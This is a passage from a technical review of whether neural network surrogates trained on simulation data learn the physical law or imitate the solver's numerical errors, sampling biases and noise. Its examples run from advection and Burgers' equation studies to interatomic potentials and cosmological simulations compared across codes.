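The advantage can also be short-lived. Suppose the wave moves three cells per step on a 100-cell grid and the linear model was trained only on single-crest waves. By their formulas, the implicit solver multiplies the height of a five-crest wave by 0.68 at each step, while the fitted model multiplies it by 1.21. The correct factor is 1, so the model's error in height is smaller at first. But its wave keeps growing, and by the third step its error exceeds the solver's. Koehler and Thuerey likewise found that the advantage in wave height disappears in long rollouts, and sooner for faster waves.

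They then trained four kinds of neural network, each with roughly 32,000 parameters. A plain convolutional network uses information from up to eleven cells away in each direction, and a dilated ResNet reaches further by skipping cells. The Fourier neural operator and the Transformer can use information from the whole grid. The training set had 300 single-crest waves, each paired with the solver's next state, and the exact solution was the reference.

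On new single-crest waves, nearly all the networks fell below a ratio of 1 after the first few steps of a 50-step rollout. This happened with both the implicit solver at three cells per step and the explicit solver at 0.9 cells per step. The implicit solver is much less accurate. Based on the solvers' Fourier symbols, it preserves 31 percent of the wave's height after 50 steps, while the explicit solver preserves 99 percent.

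Koehler and Thuerey attribute the gain to a more favourable accumulation of errors, but they do not isolate its cause. A linear stencil could not produce the gain, because a stencil that matches the solver's factor for the single-crest wave also matches the solver at every later step. The gain must therefore come from the networks' nonlinear response, or from small fitting errors that happen to bring the output closer to the physical law. For example, a network that pulls waves back towards the heights in its training data would appear to dissipate less than its solver. Measuring the networks' response to waves of several heights would test this.

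The networks differed more when the test waves contained one to five crests. Only the plain convolutional network generalised as well as the linear model had. According to Köhler, the Fourier operator and the Transformer did not beat the solver that trained them on these new states.

Restricting the networks increased their advantage. After ten steps, a convolutional network that could see four cells had a ratio of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the original network, which could see eleven. A Fourier operator limited to two wave components had a ratio of 0.59, compared with 0.88 for one with twelve. With one component it could not learn the task, and its ratio was above 6. Koehler and Thuerey conclude that extra capacity lets a network learn more of the solver's errors. They caption these ratios as results from the test with one to five crests, but the ratios look more like results from the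 single-crest test, since most first-step ratios are 1.0 and the best Fourier operator kept only the mean and the single-crest wave.

### Fronts in Burgers' equation

In Burgers' equation, the fluid's velocity u is both the quantity being carried and the speed at which it is carried. An implicit solver needs the speed at the end of the time step, which hasn't been computed yet. The usual remedy, Picard iteration, is to guess the speed, solve for u, and repeat with the result as a better guess. Koehler and Thuerey generated their training data with a solver that stops after one iteration and so moves the fluid at the speed from the start of the step. Where a steep front has formed, that speed is a poor guess, and the front travels in the wrong direction on a plot of position against time.

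A U-Net, a convolutional network that works at several grid resolutions, was trained on only the first two frames of each of 500 simulation runs, before any front had formed. When run for 20 steps, it moved the fronts more accurately than the solver that generated its training data. The table gives median ratios over 30 training runs for all the architectures tested.

| Network | Lowest ratio in ten steps | Ratio at step ten |
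|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Convolutional | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| U-Net | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| Fourier operator | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 1.68 |

The Transformer was never better than the solver. Koehler and Thuerey point out that it has no built-in bias toward local patterns or smooth waves. The U-Net and the Fourier operator lost their advantage by about the eighth step.

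Their hypothesis is that the U-Net implicitly corrects the unfinished iteration and that its convolutional form carries this correction over from smooth states to steep ones. The Poisson calculation suggests a simpler explanation. On smooth frames the old speed is nearly right, so one iteration is nearly enough and the training data contain little of the error that later spoils the fronts. A network that learned the correct local rule from those frames would have nothing to correct. Training the same network on frames that already contain fronts would test this, because its advantage should then shrink or vanish.

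The reference in this experiment was the training solver with its iteration run to convergence, using the same 60-cell grid, upwind differences and backward Euler step. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the network was closer to the converged scheme than the training solver was. Both solvers share the scheme's numerical dissipation, so the ratio would not show whether the network had learned that too.

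Koehler and Thuerey say that whether a network beats its solver depends on the equation, the solver's errors, the architecture, the training method, the error measure and the length of the rollout, and that the solver has to be inaccurate enough to leave room for improvement. They also suggest searching automatically for starting states, error measures or rollout lengths that bring the ratio below 1, much as researchers search for images that fool a classifier. Such a search would help to show when networks beat their solvers. But because favourable conditions can be found this way, one favourable ratio is weak evidence about a surrogate unless the tester fixed those choices beforehand. Köhler adds that all of this work used periodic grids and equations whose most rapidly varying terms are linear.

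### Why Patel's networks copied their solvers

Patel tested much the same kinds of network on the same advection equation, but the two studies differ in several respects.

| | Patel | Koehler and Thuerey |
|---|---|---|
| Test | One step | Rollout of up to 50 steps |
| Crests in the training waves | 1 to 31, equally strong | 1 |
| Crests in the test waves | 1 to 31 | 1, or 1 to 5 |
| Cells moved per step | 0.5 | 3, or 0.9 |
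| Fourier operator | Keeps every wavelength | Keeps 12 components of about 50 |
| Height lost per step on training waves | 60% on average for the shorter half, under upwind | 2.3% under the implicit solver |

Whether a network beats its solver probably depends most on the waves in its training data. Patel tested each network on waves that were well represented in training, so a network with low training error had to agree with its solver. Koehler and Thuerey's clearest gains on new states came at wavelengths missing from the training data, where the model's form determines its output. The linear results connect the two studies, since the advantage over the solver disappeared as the training data came to include the test waves. Patel's deliberately weakened networks still copied their schemes, although the short waves in their training profiles were also fainter. Making the short waves fainter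 is apparently not enough for a network to beat its solver if it can still learn from them.

A large solver error alone does not make a network beat its solver either. Patel's upwind solver was extremely inaccurate on short waves, and the networks learned this error because it was present throughout the training data. By contrast, in Koehler and Thuerey's test on new waves, the solver was fairly accurate on the training wave and poor on the test waves. It removed 2.3 percent of the height per step from a single-crest wave but 32 percent from one with five crests. The fluid experiment by Mohan and colleagues also fits this pattern, because their training run contained a steep front from the start and therefore had large truncation errors throughout.

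The distance a wave moves per step also affects what a convolutional network can represent. When the wave moves half a cell per step, as in Patel's experiments, a network with limited reach can copy the upwind scheme exactly but not the law. When it moves three cells per step, each cell's new value under the law is the old value three cells upstream. The implicit solver, by contrast, takes a weighted average over all upstream cells, with weights that shrink by only a quarter per cell. A network with limited reach can then represent the law exactly but not the solver. Limited reach may help explain why the convolutional network did best on new waves, but it cannot fully explain Patel's result, since the Fourier operator copied the schemes too.

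Rollouts add their own errors, which can produce a low ratio by accident. Patel's centred-difference solver for Burgers' equation left about four times too much energy in the short waves. The network trained on it began with a similar excess but ended its rollout with too little, so its short-wave energy must have been about right at some point in between. The ratio for short-wave energy at that moment would make the network look better than the solver, even though its energy was only passing from too high to too low.

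The surrogate built by Setinek and colleagues, including Koehler and Thuerey, also imitated its simulator's errors. The tests involved single predictions on the same kind of problem as in training, and Patel's results suggest that imitation is likely under those conditions.

### Learned law or offsetting errors

A low superiority ratio doesn't establish that a surrogate has learned the law. In the diffusion example, the correct weight for small steps and long waves is γ, or 0.5. The trained model's weight is 0.436, which implies a diffusion coefficient 13 percent too low. Yet the correct weight would make the model less accurate on the four-cell wave. The law gives a factor of 0.540 there, and the model's factor would be 0.500 instead of 0.564. The stencil damps short waves too strongly, while the weight learned from the solver damps them too weakly, so the two errors partly cancel. Exact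 training data would not have helped at that wavelength. The fitted weight would have been 0.488 and the error 0.028, compared with 0.024 after training on the solver's flawed data. At four cells, the provenance coefficient of the model trained on the solver is 0.19, so its remaining error is still in the same direction as the solver's.

In the Poisson example, by contrast, the solver converges on the four-cell training wave after one iteration, so the model learns a weight of exactly 1 whether the solver runs for one iteration or a hundred. The model learns the correct equation, in its central-difference form, because the training data happens not to contain the solver's main error.

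An experimenter could test whether a surrogate has learned the law or the solver by changing only the solver's error. A surrogate that has learned the law should not change. In the diffusion example, however, the weight changes from 0.5 when the surrogate is trained on the explicit solver to 0.436 when it is trained on the implicit one.

Koehler and Thuerey came close to this test when they repeated the training in the Burgers experiment with solvers that ran for more Picard iterations. The lowest ratio after the first step was 0.85 with one iteration, 0.97 with two, 1.05 with three and 1.34 with four. They conclude that the potential for superiority vanishes as the training solver improves. But the ratio is the network's error divided by the solver's, and the solver's error falls with more iterations, so the ratio would rise even if all four networks were equally accurate. The networks'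 errors against the converged solution, not divided by the solver's error, would show whether what they had learned depended on the solver.

For advection, the most direct test would be to measure the Fourier symbol of a network that has beaten its solver. Patel notes that Koehler and Thuerey judged their networks by overall error and rollouts and did not measure these symbols. If a network had learned the law, its symbol would match the law's at every wavelength, including those missing from the training data, and would stay the same when the training solver changed. If errors were cancelling, the symbol would move closer to the law's at some wavelengths and further away at others, as the diffusion model's factor does. The Burgers networks have no single symbol, so the corresponding check is to compare the speed and thickness of their fronts with those in a solution on a much finer grid.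 The thickness would show any numerical dissipation that the networks share with both solvers.

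## Experiments that change the sampling and noise of the training data

A network can also fit simulated data through regularities that come from the choice of starting states and boundaries, or from noise, rather than from the physical law or the solver. One example is the crude rule that shrinks every wave by 0.12 percent per step, which works only because every training wave has a single crest. Researchers study such regularities by changing the starting states, boundaries or noise while keeping the solver the same.

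### Directions that the data leave undetermined

Take two tanks of water standing side by side, with temperatures a and b measured relative to the room. At each time step their average falls by 1 percent as they lose heat to the room, and the difference between them halves as they exchange heat:

a_new = 0.745 a + 0.245 b,  b_new = 0.245 a + 0.745 b.

Suppose the training runs begin after the tanks have reached the same temperature, so every stored state lies on the line a = b. A linear model has four numbers to learn, but these data only require each row of its matrix to add up to 0.99, which leaves one number in each row free. A matrix with 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere fits the data perfectly, although its tanks exchange no heat. A matrix with 0.99 off the diagonal and zeros on it also fits perfectly, although its tanks swap temperatures at every step. More data from the same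 line or a more accurate solver would not determine which matrix is correct.

Floryan (2024), in *On instabilities in neural network-based physics simulators*, worked out which matrix training produces. Gradient descent corrects the model along directions in which the data vary and leaves the random initial weights unchanged along the others. Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2025), in *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, prove a similar result for equilibrium problems:

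W = A P + W₀ (I − P),

where A is the true matrix, W₀ holds the initial weights, and P projects a state onto the directions present in the data. For the tanks, P replaces both temperatures with their average. If W₀ is zero, the trained model removes any temperature difference in one step. If W₀ has 0.6 on the diagonal and −0.6 off it, the trained model multiplies the difference by 1.2 at every step, and a difference of a millionth of a degree exceeds one degree after 76 steps.

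Floryan points out that the physics itself causes this problem. Strong damping quickly removes some kinds of motion, so the data contain no examples of them. A model trained on a very stable system can therefore be unstable. A model can learn directions in which the data vary only a little, but it does so slowly. If the data vary a hundredth as much in one direction as in another, training takes 10,000 times as long to correct the weights in the direction with less variation.

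Something similar happens in turbulence, where the networks are nonlinear and the theorem doesn't apply. Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, trained a surrogate on three-dimensional turbulence and compared its response to small disturbances with the solver's. In one step, the solver reduced a random fine-scale disturbance to 42 percent of its size, while the surrogate slightly enlarged it. The fastest-growing disturbance they found for the solver grew to 1.04 times its size. The surrogate's grew to 2.86 times its size and had an almost unrelated direction, so the surrogate had not copied this instability from the solver.

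They then chose a few hundred disturbed states on which the surrogate was likely to fail, ran the same solver from each, and added the results to the training data. The median time before a rollout failed rose from 21 steps to 721, but only to 47 when the same amount of new data came from ordinary runs. Since the solver was the same throughout, the difference came from which states the training data contained.

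### Changing the loads and boundaries

Queiruga and colleagues tested these limits on the one-dimensional Poisson equation for a loaded string. They built 25 datasets, with loads made of one to eight polynomial, sine or cosine terms, or of random straight segments. They trained each type of model on one dataset at a time and tested it on all the others. The linear model remained accurate on any linear combination of its training loads. On other loads, its squared error rose by a factor of about 10 billion. Only the dataset of random straight segments determined the linear model's whole matrix, because those loads can take any values at the grid points.

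The Fourier neural operator and DeepONet, another architecture for learning solutions of differential equations, failed in a similar pattern. An ordinary network with a hidden layer did well only on the dataset it was trained on. A DeepONet trained to satisfy the Poisson equation directly, instead of matching stored solutions, showed the same pattern, though less sharply. This is good evidence that the limitation comes from the sampling, because that network had no solver output to imitate and its training objective contained the correct law.

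Boundary conditions can restrict what a network learns in the same way. Shikhman (2026), in *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, trained Fourier neural operators on the Poisson equation on a square, with values fixed on two edges and slopes fixed on the other two. These values and slopes followed random smooth curves. In a second set of curves, the values were 0.6 higher on average and the slopes were somewhat larger. The loads inside the square came from the same distribution for both sets.

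| Network | Relative error on the first set of boundaries | Relative error on the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first set | 0.078 | 0.489 |
| Trained on the second set | 0.601 | 0.102 |
| Trained on the first set without boundary inputs | 0.999 | 1.001 |

Under the law, raising the values at both fixed edges by 0.6 raises the whole solution by 0.6, so a network that had learned the law would have handled that change correctly. But the training solutions were inaccurate. Shikhman computed them with 220 iterations of a slowly converging method and computed the test solutions with 320. On the 64 × 64 grid used here, roughly 93 percent of the smoothest part of the initial error remains after 220 iterations, and roughly 91 percent remains after 320.

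Even so, solver imitation does not explain the failure. With a fixed number of iterations, the unfinished solver is also a linear rule, and a network that had learned it exactly would work on new boundaries too. The different iteration counts may account for some of the error, but the second network had the same mismatch and still reached 0.102 on its own boundaries. The remaining explanation is that each network fitted a rule that works only near its training boundaries. Shikhman used only one random seed, so the exact figures could change with another.

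### A benchmark of physics foundation models

Physics foundation models are networks trained on many equations in the hope that they will work on new problems. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five architectures: DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon. Each had four versions, one trained from scratch and three fine-tuned from pretrained models of different sizes. The eight test systems included spreading populations, chemical patterns, turbulent flows and waves. Each model had to predict the next ten frames of a simulation from the previous five.

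Chu and colleagues varied the complexity of the starting state, and they varied the saving interval by keeping every frame of a detailed run or skipping some. Five levels of each gave 25 test conditions. The training data covered three of them: a short interval with simple states, a medium interval with medium states, and a long interval with complex states. Three training mixtures weighted these three conditions differently. The table gives the relative error averaged over all models and equations.

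| Test condition | Mostly simple training data | Balanced | Mostly complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| New combination within the training range | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| Starting states outside the range | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| Saving interval outside the range | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
| Both outside the range | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 |

With balanced training data, unfamiliar starting states raised the error by 28 percent, while unfamiliar intervals between saved frames nearly doubled it. Longer intervals are harder for any model because the state changes more between frames, but on waves the error was also about nine times as large at the unfamiliar short interval, where consecutive frames differ less. The models had apparently learned how far waves travel between frames at the training intervals, rather than a rule they could apply to other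 intervals.

Chu and colleagues also report that more complex training data made the models relatively less robust. They divide a model's error in a new condition by its error in the familiar ones, and for unfamiliar intervals this ratio rose from 4.33 to 4.98, although the average absolute error fell, as the table shows. The ratio also gives a lot of weight to easy equations, since a small increase in error raises it sharply when the familiar error is around 0.01. The absolute improvement was uneven too. Compared with balanced data, mostly complex data reduced the error by 9.5 percent for complex states at long intervals but increased it by 7.6 percent for simple states at short ones. The gap in average error between familiar conditions and unfamiliar intervals stayed at about 0.20 with all three mixtures.

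Pretraining did not reliably fix the problem either. Among models of the same size, it increased the error for 37.5 percent of architecture-equation pairs. It tripled the medium Poseidon model's error on the equation for spreading populations. The medium and large pretrained models did worse than the small one in a quarter of their results.

The same simulator produced all the training and test data, so these gaps between conditions reflect sampling. For the same reason, the benchmark cannot show whether a model that does well has learned the law or the simulator's approximation of it.

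### Noise that imitates an instrument

Researchers usually add artificial noise to simulated training data when the network will analyse real measurements. The network then learns to interpret signals with that kind of noise, and may fail on signals with other kinds even if the simulated physics is perfect.

*Assessing the robustness of amortized simulation-based inference to transient noise* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that infers the mass and spin of a black hole from its ringdown, the fading gravitational wave after a merger. Liu and colleagues trained the network on simulated signals with the steady Gaussian noise expected from the design of the LIGO detector. On data with that noise, its estimates agreed with those of a standard statistical method. They then added glitches, short bursts produced by a model of real detector noise, without changing the signal. The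 inferred probabilities shifted most when the glitch fell within the first 0.04 seconds, while the signal was strong. The training data contained no glitches, so the network could not have learned to separate them from the wave. But even an ideal method would lose some information to a glitch, and Liu and colleagues did not train a second network with glitches to measure how much of the shift was avoidable.

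In *Domain-Adaptive Neural Posterior Estimation for Strong Gravitational Lens Analysis*, Swierc, Tamargo-Arizmendi and colleagues (2024) trained a network on almost noiseless images of distant galaxies whose light a nearer galaxy has bent, then tested it on images with the noise of a real sky survey. The lens properties in both sets came from the same ranges. For one measure of the lens's shape, the spread of the errors rose from 0.03 to 0.75 on the noisy images, although the true values lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The network was also far too confident in its answers. Including noisy images in training, without their correct answers, reduced the spread to about 0.07, so most of the failure was avoidable.

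### Noise left by the computation

Some noise comes from the calculation itself. A program that samples at random gives a slightly different answer each time it runs, and a program with loose tolerances can leave errors that vary erratically from case to case.

Chemists have measured numerical errors in the data used to train machine-learned potentials, which are models that predict the forces on atoms. The training forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method. In an isolated molecule, the forces on all the atoms must add up to zero. Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, found nonzero totals in several widely used datasets. They recomputed 1,000 structures from each of four datasets with the same physical approximations but stricter numerical settings. The typical error in a force component was 1.7 meV/Å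 (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström) in SPICE, 4.8 in AIMNet2, 26.9 in Transition1x and 33.2 in ANI-1x. A few outliers accounted for most of the Transition1x error. The best general-purpose potentials have errors of around 10 meV/Å, so the errors in some of the data are larger than those of the models.

Training on squared error pushes a network's predictions towards the average force for similar structures, so irregular errors in the training forces tend to cancel. This is another way a network can become more accurate than its training data, but the usual test hides the improvement because the test forces contain errors too. If a potential has a true error of 10 meV/Å and the test forces have independent errors of 33 meV/Å, its measured error is about 35 meV/Å.

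Sahoo, Maraschin and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into CO dimerization at electrified Cu interfaces*, found evidence of this cancellation. They trained potentials on loosely converged DFT forces and tested them on calculations with a stopping criterion 100 times stricter. To their surprise, the potentials could predict the stricter forces. Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026), in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*, trained models on data from a simple, known force law with added Gaussian noise, then tested them on noise-free data. Noise of up to 0.1 meV/Å had little effect. Errors rose with more noise, but they rose least for MACE, the most complex of the three models.

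Gaussian noise is a favourable case because it has no pattern for a network to learn. Kuryla and colleagues found that the largest errors in the SPICE data were often in structures containing bromine or iodine, a pattern that a network could learn. Setinek and colleagues trained a surrogate on unfinished simulations of an elastic solid, and it learned the simulator's error, which varied smoothly with the number of iterations.

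### Noise added to stabilise rollouts

Noise can also be useful in training. Suppose the data have a typical size s along some direction, and the true update multiplies that part of the state by g. If the trainer adds random noise of size n to the inputs, the best linear fit is no longer g but

g × s² / (s² + n²).

The noise makes the inputs larger on average without a proportional increase in the targets, so the fitted factor is too small. Along a direction without data, s is zero, so the fitted factor is also zero. Floryan explains that the noise therefore causes strong damping along that direction, where the initial weights would otherwise have determined the model's behaviour. This stabilises the model but also adds false damping along the directions that the data determine.

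For the two tanks, adding noise a tenth as large as the temperatures to the training data makes the model remove any temperature difference between them in one step, instead of letting it grow by 20 percent. But the average temperature now falls by 2 percent per step instead of 1 percent. After 100 steps, 14 percent of the initial temperature is left instead of the correct 37 percent.

This false damping resembles numerical dissipation because short waves usually have the least energy, so noise makes the model damp them most. On the 64-cell grid, the upwind scheme multiplies a wave with 16 crests by 0.707 at each step and moves it to the correct position. A linear model trained on exact data with added noise 0.64 times the size of that wave would do the same. Its provenance coefficient at that wavelength would be 1, although none of its data came from the upwind scheme.

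For nonlinear flows, Dai and colleagues attribute the problem to the training targets, because noise injection pairs a disturbed state with the future of the undisturbed one. This target is nearly correct for fine-scale noise, since the real flow removes most of it in one step. But a surrogate's own errors are mostly large-scale, and the solver preserves 94 percent of such an error over one step. Training a network to remove these errors in one step would therefore teach it damping that is in neither the physical law nor the solver.

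Users may accept this in exchange for stability. Liu, Zanna and Bruna (2026), in *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations*, describe a continuous trade-off in which adding more noise to the current state keeps long rollouts realistic but makes the next state less accurate. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) reports the same trade-off for shallow-water flow, where noise helped in very long rollouts but the best model without it was more accurate for the first 25 hours.

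### Separating these effects from solver imitation

An experimenter needs to run two experiments, one that resamples the starting states while keeping the solver fixed and one that changes the solver while keeping the starting states fixed. Suppose a network trained on single-crest upwind waves returns a four-crest wave at 86 percent of its height after one trip around the domain, as the crude rule would. Retraining it with four-crest waves from the same solver would lower this to 8 percent, showing that the first result depended on the sampling. A network that had already learned the upwind scheme would give 8 percent both times. Switching to Crank–Nicolson data, which preserve wave height, would change both networks' answers to 100 percent, so changing the solver alone would not distinguish them.

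Research on molecules includes both kinds of experiment. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) keeps the DFT method fixed and changes the molecules, for instance by training on butane and testing on nonane, a longer chain of the same kind. The forces were first checked to be well converged, so that numerical noise could not explain the potentials' failures on new molecules. *Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era with the Quantum Accelerator* (2026) keeps the structures fixed and changes the DFT settings. When the test forces were computed with the same settings as the training data, the measured force errors of five potentials fell by 15 to 30 percent, so the potentials had learned something specific to those settings.

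A solver's influence can be too small to detect by varying its precision. *Application-specific machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) trained potentials on the same structures at six levels of DFT precision. At the higher levels, the potentials' own limits caused more error than the remaining DFT imprecision, so further precision made little difference.

Experiments should vary noise separately from sampling. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) does this in a simple problem where a network infers the centre of a cloud of points. Some tests move the range of possible centres, and others widen the cloud or add outliers, so each failure has one known cause.

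Changing the saving interval can also help distinguish false damping caused by noise injected in training from damping caused by the solver. If the states of the frictionless spring are 0.1 time units apart and the noise is a tenth as large as the motion, an accurate learner learns a false damping rate of 0.0995. With states 0.2 apart, the rate falls to 0.0498 because the noise acts half as often. Damping from the solver would stay the same, since it depends on the solver's step and not on the saving interval.

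Resampling can also change the solver's error, because steeper starting states have larger truncation errors. Queiruga and colleagues found a related effect when they supplied the form of the Poisson equation and fitted only its coefficient. More varied polynomial loads made the estimate of the coefficient worse, because the difference formula in their model is exact only for simple loads. Experimenters who resample the starting states should therefore measure the solver's error on the new states or repeat the comparison with a much more accurate solver.

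## Tests on data from a different simulation code

Experimenters can also test a trained network on output from another group's code, rather than alter their own solver. A network that relies on one code's errors should do worse on the second code, unless both codes make the same errors. Cosmologists have taken this test furthest. They have several independently written programs that simulate the same expanding universe, and no exact solution to check them against. Their networks are also meant for real sky surveys, such as DESI and Euclid, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

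These networks take a finished simulation and estimate two constants that went into it, rather than predicting the next state. One is the matter density Ωm, the fraction of the universe's total density that is matter. The other, σ8, measures how unevenly matter is spread on large scales. In the main training sets, Ωm runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and σ8 from 0.6 to 1.0.

Researchers run the test with two kinds of code. Gravity-only codes follow particles of dark matter under their own attraction and all solve the same equations, so if a network fails to transfer between them, the numerics are the likely cause. Other codes also simulate gas, stars and black holes. Stars and black holes are too small to resolve, so these codes represent them with subgrid models, which differ from group to group. A network that fails to transfer between these codes may have learned the first code's numerical errors,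 or physics that the second code doesn't assume.

### Codes that compute only gravity

In *Robust field-level inference of cosmological parameters with dark matter halos*, Shao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) trained graph neural networks on simulations run with the Gadget code, each with 256³ particles. The input is a list of halos, the dense clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. The network links each halo to its near neighbours, passes information along the links, and estimates cosmological parameters with uncertainties. Its design guarantees that rotating or shifting all the halos together doesn't change the result.

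The networks were then tested on simulations from five other codes, which compute gravity in different ways. Abacus and PKDGrav3 add up forces between particles, treating each distant group of particles as a unit. CUBEP³M, like Gadget, combines forces between particles with forces computed on a grid. Enzo and Ramses use a grid whose cells become finer where matter collects. The table shows the average relative error on new Gadget runs and whether the network also worked on the other codes.

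| Constant | Information about each halo | Error on Gadget | Transfer to other gravity codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ωm | Position | 10.1% | Yes |
| Ωm | Speed | 17.4% | Yes |
| Ωm | Position and speed | 5.6% | Yes |
| σ8 | Position and mass | 5.9% | Only for halos of about 300 particles or more |
| Both | Position, speed, concentration and peak orbital speed | 2.7% for Ωm, 2.2% for σ8 | No |

The best transferable Ωm network had an error of about 6 percent on 50 runs each from Abacus, CUBEP³M, PKDGrav3 and Ramses, regardless of the size of the smallest halos included. It was also accurate on Enzo, but the test included only one Enzo run.

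This success depended on how Shao and colleagues built the training lists. Enzo and Ramses produce far fewer small halos than the other codes, and the first networks, trained on one list per simulation, did not transfer. The team then made 20 lists from each simulation, each with a minimum halo size chosen at random between 100 and 700 particles. The network could now infer little about Ωm from the number of halos in a list, so it had to rely on how the halos cluster and move. The number of halos does depend on the physical constants, so this also removed some real information.

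### The limit of 300 particles

The σ8 network worked on Abacus, CUBEP³M and PKDGrav3 at every halo size. On Enzo and Ramses, it failed when the halo list included halos of fewer than about 300 particles. All the codes solve the same equations, so this failure is good evidence of a numerical artifact. The grid may be the cause. A 100-particle halo that is 200 times denser than average has a radius only about half the width of Ramses's coarsest cell, so it can form properly only if the code refines the grid there in time.

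But the limit depends on more than the number of particles in the test halos. Shao and colleagues also tested the network on runs with eight times as many particles, both in total and in a halo of a given mass, and raised the minimum halo sizes by the same factor. The σ8 network needed halos of at least 3,200 particles, which have the same mass as 400-particle halos in the original runs. If particle number were the only problem, halos of 800 particles would have been large enough.

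The network may have learned what small halos look like from the coarser Gadget runs, which better test data could not change. Alternatively, the codes may produce different halos at that mass even with more particles. Retraining on the finer Gadget runs would help distinguish between these explanations, because the limit should fall to a lower mass if the coarse training data were responsible.

Concentration and peak orbital speed, in the table's last row, depend mostly on the centre of a halo. Adding them more than halved the error on Gadget, so a researcher who tested only on Gadget would have chosen this network as the best. But the network no longer transferred to the other codes, even for halos of 800 particles. Its estimates of Ωm on those codes were too high and its estimates of σ8 too low. Shao and colleagues attribute this to differences between codes in the inner parts of halos.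 The errors went in the same direction on every other code, so Gadget's halo centres, or the settings used for Gadget, may be the unusual ones.

Changing the halo finder, the program that decides which particles belong to which halo, raised the Ωm network's error more than changing the gravity solver did. Shao and colleagues had used the halo finder Rockstar for every gravity code, so their comparison of the codes missed this dependence. When they applied another halo finder, SUBFIND, to the same Gadget particles, the Ωm error rose to about 15 percent. The σ8 error ranged from 24 percent with the smallest halos included to 11 percent without them.

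### Codes that include gas

Most studies that include gas use CAMELS, a collection of thousands of simulations of small regions of the universe. It contains several suites, including IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid and Magneticum. Each suite has its own code and subgrid models for exploding stars and the energy that black holes release.

In *Multifield Cosmology with Artificial Intelligence*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Anglés-Alcázar and colleagues (2021) trained a network on maps of gas temperature from IllustrisTNG. On new maps from the same suite, it inferred Ωm to about 3.5 percent and σ8 to about 5.3 percent. On SIMBA maps, both its estimates and its stated uncertainties were wrong. The researchers suggest that the failure could come from differences in subgrid physics between the suites or from numerical artifacts the network learned, but they do not choose between these explanations.

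The physical difference is large. When both suites start from the same initial state, SIMBA's gas ends up visibly hotter over long distances because its black holes drive fast jets. Networks trained on maps of total matter transferred between the two suites, which makes an error in the gravity calculation an unlikely cause. But the two codes solve the equations for gas differently, and errors in those solutions would show up in the temperature maps. The code and the subgrid model change together in CAMELS. Running both subgrid models in one code, or one subgrid model in both codes, would separate the explanations.

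The halo networks of Shao and colleagues show a similar pattern. Their Ωm network worked on all four gas suites, although it was trained on simulations with only gravity. Their σ8 network, which uses halo masses, failed on all four, though less badly on the more massive halos. Exploding stars and black holes can push gas out of a halo, changing its mass, and the training simulations did not include this effect. The missing physics probably explains the failure, since the same network worked well on several gravity codes.

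### Inferring the matter density from one galaxy

Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, found that a network could infer Ωm to about 10 percent from the properties of a single simulated galaxy, such as the mass and heavy-element content of its stars. They suggest that Ωm changes how much dark matter a galaxy contains, which affects its properties differently from exploding stars or black holes. But networks trained on either IllustrisTNG or SIMBA failed on galaxies from the other.

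A follow-up by Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2023), also titled *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, added galaxies from Astrid and Magneticum. For each galaxy they computed

χ² = (true Ωm − predicted Ωm)² / (uncertainty stated by the network)².

A value above 10 means the prediction is wrong by more than 3.2 times its stated uncertainty. If the uncertainties were right and the errors followed a bell curve, about 0.16 percent of galaxies would have errors this large. The network trained on IllustrisTNG made errors this large for 27 percent of SIMBA galaxies, 5 percent of Astrid galaxies and 38 percent of Magneticum galaxies.

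The network therefore gave reasonable answers for most galaxies and very bad ones for a minority. When Echeverri and colleagues removed every galaxy with χ² above 7, the networks trained on IllustrisTNG and Astrid worked on all the suites, except for Magneticum galaxies with Ωm above about 0.3. But removing the worst predictions would make any network look better, and computing χ² requires the true answer, which is unknown for real galaxies.

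The worst failures may be a sampling problem. For the network trained on Astrid, Echeverri and colleagues looked at the ten galaxies with the highest χ² in each of the other suites and found that their properties lay at or beyond the edge of the training data. A network can fail on such galaxies without having learned any numerical artifact. Echeverri and colleagues suggest that astronomers might be able to identify these galaxies from their properties alone and exclude them, but they have not tested this.

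Networks trained on two suites together worked on both but still failed on a third. The network may first identify which suite a galaxy comes from and then apply that suite's rule, in which case training would not push it to find a rule that holds for both suites.

### Training a network to ignore the suite

Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle*. Their network compresses a map of neutral hydrogen into a set of numbers and infers Ωm and σ8 from them. A second network, the classifier, uses the same numbers to predict which suite the map came from. Training rewards the first network for accurate estimates and penalises it when the classifier is correct. They trained on IllustrisTNG and SIMBA and tested on Astrid and EAGLE, another CAMELS suite.

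The method hid the suite from the classifier, whose score fell from 0.97 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In Jo and colleagues' best network, the average error on the two new suites fell by about 17 percent for Ωm and 38 percent for σ8. But they also retrained the networks many times, and the average gains over those runs were much smaller. The last column below is a new calculation of the error from always answering with the middle of the range (0.3 for Ωm, 0.8 for σ8), assuming the true values are evenly spread.

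| Constant | New suite | Ordinary training | Training with the classifier | Always the middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ωm | Astrid | 15.7% | 14.1% | 44% |
| Ωm | EAGLE | 16.9% | 17.9% | 44% |
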